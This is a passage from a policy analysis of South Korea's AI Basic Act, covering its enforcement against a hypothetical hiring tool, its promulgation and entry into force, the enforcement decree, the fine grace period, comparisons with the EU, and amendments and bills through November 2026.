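If the developer never arranges any human oversight and a rejected applicant reports it, the ministry can open an investigation, demand documents and send officials to the company's premises. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to fix the problem. However long the breach lasted, the ministry can fine the company only if it disobeys that order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won. If the developer had failed to give the advance notice in step 2, the ministry could have fined it without issuing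 an order.

The employer's position is less clear. The Act divides AI business operators into those that develop and provide AI and those that use a developer's AI to offer products or services. Shin & Kim says the two categories have different obligations, but Articles 31 and 34 impose their duties on "AI business operators" without distinguishing between them. An employer that uses the tool only for its own recruitment does not obviously offer anyone an AI product. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the division as roughly between developers and deployers, meaning organisations that put AI to use. On that reading, the employer is a deployer and would share the developer's duties. Otherwise it is a "user", which the Act defines as someone who receives an AI product or service, and the developer has to protect it. The groups had asked the same question about a hospital in October, and the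 adopted text left it unresolved.

### What the rejected applicant can do

The applicant is an affected person under either reading. Under Article 3, affected persons should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the reasons behind an AI decision, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. They can also report violations to the ministry. Chang and colleagues consider both to be improvements on the government's original proposal, but criticise the Act for failing to set out affected persons' rights and remedies.

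They are right, because Article 3 is a statement of principle. It does not specify whether the developer or the employer has to give the explanation, and the Act provides no fine for refusing to give it. A complaint to the ministry might improve the tool for later applicants, but it would not give this applicant a new decision or compensation under the Act.

The advance notice does not help the applicant much either, because the developer must give it to users. The employer, which chose and paid for the AI tool, has a right to be told that it uses AI. The applicant has no such right under Article 31 unless the employer also counts as an AI business operator and the applicant as its user. Park considers this a basic mistake in the statute. Park argues that laws on risky products should protect everyone the product may harm, and that a business customer can protect itself through its contract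 with the supplier.

Park, a critic of heavy regulation, advised the science ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU's approach and later led work on proposals to amend the Act, so is hardly a neutral observer. The point about the missing protection is more convincing because Park and the civil society groups agree on it, even though the groups want more regulation. But Park overstates it in writing that the impact assessment is the only rule that protects affected persons. Risk management and human oversight in Article 34 could also protect applicants, even though the article refers to protecting "users".

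The Personal Information Protection Act gives some applicants a stronger right. Under its Article 37-2, which Chang and colleagues describe, people can refuse a decision or demand an explanation when a fully automated system has processed their personal information and the result significantly affects their rights or obligations. The AI Basic Act leaves that right in place. But the right applies only to fully automated decisions, and Article 34 of the AI Basic Act requires human oversight of high-impact AI. If an employer meets that requirement by having a recruiter approve each rejection, the applicant may lose the stronger right and have only Article 3 to rely on.

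## Promulgation in January 2025, entry into force in January 2026 and changes since

The Assembly sent the AI Basic Act to the government on 10 January 2025, according to Andrews. Finance minister Choi Sang-mok, who had become acting president when the Assembly impeached Han Duck-soo, then had 15 days to promulgate the bill or send it back. The Korea Legislation Research Institute dates the promulgation to 21 January. Promulgation requires the Cabinet's approval, so the Cabinet must have approved the bill between those two dates.

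| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | The plenary passes the bill |
| 10 January 2025 | The Assembly sends it to the government |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates it as Act No. 20676 |
| 21 January 2026 | The president signs the enforcement decree |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act, the decree and most of the first substantive amendment take effect |
| 24 January 2026 | The decree's provisions on digital medical devices take effect |
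| 21 July 2026 | The rest of that amendment takes effect |
| April 2027 | A further amendment, on training data, is due to take effect |

The Act took effect the day after the first anniversary of its promulgation. Some guides get one of the two dates wrong by a day, an error that may come from assuming that the Act took effect on the anniversary itself. CSET introduces its translation as a law "passed in January 2025", which confuses promulgation with the vote.

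The American law firm Foley & Lardner mistakenly counted the 15 days from the vote and concluded that the president's time to veto the bill would run out on 10 January 2025. The period runs from the transfer, as Shin & Kim explained four days after the vote. If Andrews's date for the transfer is right, the period began on 10 January and would have ended on 25 January.

At a Cabinet meeting on 21 January, the day the government promulgated the AI Basic Act, Choi vetoed another AI bill, which reclassified AI digital textbooks as "educational materials", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbook 'Educational Materials' Law Vetoed*. The education ministry argued that the bill would rule out any textbook using such technology, could shift the cost to pupils and parents, and was unfair to publishers whose books had already passed certification. The two decisions are consistent, since both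 helped to bring AI into wider use. The politics differed, because the government and the ruling party opposed the textbook bill, whereas both main parties had voted for the AI Basic Act.

### Writing the decree

The Act left a year for the government to write the detailed rules and for companies to prepare. In January 2025 the science ministry planned to prepare the rules in the first half of the year, Asia Business Daily reported. But it did not present a draft decree until 8 September, and it held the formal consultation from 12 November to 22 December, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. A presidential election in June, after Yoon's removal from office, probably explains part of the delay. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, so companies had one day between the final text and the start of their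 duties.

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) had put a draft of the decree online with two notices and five guidelines and, according to its press release, would accept comments until 21 January 2026. If that date is right, the comment period was still open on the day the president signed the decree.

Others responded to the Act before the drafts came out. The internet industry's association did so in a paper on 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, and by March 2025 a group of 65 experts was seeking amendments.

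In September 2025 the American think tank ITIF published *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), a detailed critique in Korean by Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar. They praised the sections on data, clusters, training and expansion abroad as a possible model for other countries, but objected to the regulation. They considered the definition of AI too broad, and thought the computation threshold, the labels and the high-impact rules would create paperwork without making companies more accountable. They wanted the Assembly to amend the Act's structure.

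Civil society groups agreed that the Act did little to make companies accountable, but wanted stronger duties. They repeated their complaint that the law protects "users" better than affected persons. The Human Rights Commission objected that the decree did not define high-impact AI clearly enough, and that the people whose rights were most likely to be violated remained unprotected. A decree could have clarified the high-impact category, but it could do much less to add the missing rights because it only fills in what the statute delegates.

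In its November release, the ministry described a focus on "promoting rather than regulating" and "the minimum necessary requirements". By then, the minister in charge of writing the rules was Bae Kyung-hoon, who had asked for minimal standards as LG's research head at the September 2024 hearing.

### The computation threshold

The safety duties in Article 32 apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold.

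A fixed threshold may also eventually miss some of the models Article 32 was meant to cover, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computation. ITIF was right to doubt the threshold, although its concern was the burden on companies.

### Fines and investigations

The ministry also set a guidance period of at least one year before it would impose fines, which Digital Today describes as "a de facto deferral of regulation". Counted from the Act's entry into force, the period cannot end before 22 January 2027, so it is still running in December 2026. The Act's duties have nevertheless applied since January 2026.

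The ministry has also promised to open investigations only in exceptional cases, which according to Digital Today means those involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Article 40 gives it much broader power to investigate, which had alarmed an Assembly aide in 2024.

The rejected job applicant's complaint may therefore achieve nothing. The ministry would first have to accept that a hiring tool without human oversight amounts to a human rights violation. Even then, the developer would not be fined during the guidance period for failing to give advance notice, the only breach in this example that the Act punishes without a prior order.

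The absence of fines would therefore be weak evidence that companies comply. Demand at a support desk for questions about the Act is one small sign of their interest. Weekly consultations there had fallen to a third, according to a ZDNet Korea headline of 31 March 2026. Companies may have found their answers or decided that the matter could wait.

Even during the guidance period, the Act matters to companies planning a product. The US government's International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advises American firms to assess compliance before they launch in Korea, especially if they offer generative, high-impact or large-scale AI. The advice is sensible because a company that ignores the duties now may have to redesign its product when the period ends.

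### Was Korea first?

Reports in January 2026, including those by Digital Today and Yonhap, often called Korea the first country with such a law in force. The Lao news agency KPL carried the Yonhap report under the title *Republic of Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026). The headline is wrong about enactment, because the Assembly had passed the law 13 months earlier and the EU had adopted its own before that. Kyoungjin Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, more accurately places Korea second after the EU.

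The EU introduced its AI Act in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, so European companies had binding duties well before Korean ones. But Korea was ahead on rules for high-risk AI. Its equivalent duties for high-impact AI started on 22 January 2026 with the rest of the AI Basic Act, while the EU postponed its main high-risk rules from August 2026 until December 2027 or later.

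Calling Korea's law the "first in the world" to take full effect depends on a narrow definition of a comprehensive AI law. Japan's law to promote AI took full effect in September 2025, though it places few duties on companies, and Kazakhstan's general AI law took effect a few days before Korea's. "Full effect" is also a generous description of a law whose regulator had suspended the fines. The defensible claim is that Korea applied a complete set of duties for high-impact AI before the EU did.

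### The first amendment

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. On 30 December 2025 it passed a text, again negotiated between the parties, that merged nine bills. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's current version of the Act lists this amendment as Act No. 21311, promulgated on 20 January 2026. It was the first amendment to change policy. The same page lists an earlier one, Act No. 21065 of 1 October 2025, but that was almost certainly a technical adjustment to that day's reorganisation of government ministries.

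According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*, the amendment reorganised the presidential AI committee as the National AI Strategy Committee, provided for AI research institutes and gave the state a legal basis for supplying public data as training data. The government must also consider the views of disabled and older people when it makes AI policy, and may help people who cannot afford AI services. None of these provisions changed the obligations of companies with high-impact AI.

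Two provisions on public purchasing matter more. State institutions must give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods or services, and the amendment provides grounds to exempt them from liability for damage that results. If the exemption covers only an institution's own losses, it just makes officials less afraid to try something new. If it also covers harm to the public, a welfare claimant could find it harder to get compensation for a wrong decision, while the state is encouraging agencies to use more AI. The first reading is more likely for a rule about purchasing, but the statute should specify which one applies.

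These purchasing rules and the support for vulnerable groups took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Six months after the Act came into force, Edaily found industry still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI. Companies had raised the same complaint before the vote.

### New plans and new bills

In February 2026 the government published the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, which Article 6 requires every three years. It is meant to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The strategy committee and the ministry prepared a draft within three months, after about 100 meetings. The plan's 12 fields include computing infrastructure, AI models, regulatory reform and a strong AI-based defence.

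The AI Basic Act had only allowed the state to support data centres. On 9 June 2026, the government promulgated a separate special act on AI data centres, as Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차*. Developers can now obtain their permits through a single contact point, the science ministry, and the authorities have time limits for their decisions. Smaller data centres outside the Seoul region are exempt from a power grid impact assessment.

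The Cabinet approved a further amendment to the AI Basic Act on 13 October, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026). Organisations that produce training data in government projects will have to supply it to AI Hub, a public library that held 945 state-funded datasets at the end of 2025. They can refuse on grounds such as trade secrets, privacy, copyright or national security. The amendment helps universities and small firms that cannot collect such data themselves, but it does not help writers and musicians find out whether a company has trained a model on their work.

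Changes to companies' duties have moved more slowly. At the end of March 2026 the ministry set up a group of about 50 people to review the Act, with separate panels for academics and legal specialists, industry, and civil society. A smaller group began turning the panels' ideas into draft articles in September, as ZDNet Korea reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). Where the panels disagree sharply, the smaller group may write two versions of an article. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter of 2026. Civil society has a formal role in this review, which it did not have when the science committee merged the bills in 2024.

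Members of the Assembly did not wait for the result. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, and Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, describes most of them:

| Lead sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | Companies would set limits in advance on what an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, may do |
| Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic Party) | The Act would state that developers may use training data that is not personal information |
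| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | Simple edits such as colour correction would need no AI label |
| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | Public bodies would carry out security reviews before using AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) | Developers would add machine-readable labels, and service providers labels that people can see |
| Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | The state could designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety |
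| Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) | AI that assigns work or manages staff would count as high-impact |

The most striking proposal came from Kim Sung-won, whose 2024 bill had kept the principle of "permit first, regulate later". Two years later Kim wanted the state to manage the riskiest models, arguing that high-performance AI had made new security threats real. The new bill could also close the gap left by the computation threshold if the government designated models by what they can do.

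Ahn's bill addresses a simpler problem. The Act puts the labelling duty on AI business operators in general, so a developer and the company that builds a service on its model can each expect the other to add the label. Giving each a different task would fix this with little added burden.

### The decision of 6 November 2026

The number of bills had itself become a problem. Members and the government introduced 477 bills mentioning AI between the opening of the 22nd Assembly and 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous one. On 6 November the strategy committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation (Kim Dong-won, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, ZDNet Korea, 2026). Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or the decrees under them before proposing a new statute, and should clarify companies' present duties instead of adding to them.

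Quick legislation remains possible where the misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. This approach resembles "permit first, regulate later", applied to lawmaking as a whole rather than to individual products. Unlike in 2023, however, companies already have duties under the AI Basic Act.

The framework guides ministries but does not bind the Assembly. Of the summer's bills, Ahn's and Kim Woo-young's proposals on labels fit it well because they make an existing duty more precise. Kim Hyun's rules for AI agents fit it less well because they would create a new duty, and supporters would have to show that the danger is already real.

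Defence and national security are the main exception. Because the AI Basic Act does not apply there, the committee wants the government to consider a separate law first. It gave task forces on superintelligence and cybersecurity deadlines in the first half of 2027, but Kim Dong-won reports none for the defence law. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, had told the judiciary committee in December 2024 that separate legislation could follow if necessary. Nearly two years later the law was still only an intention, while the national plan already counted defence among the fields in which Korea should expand its use of AI.
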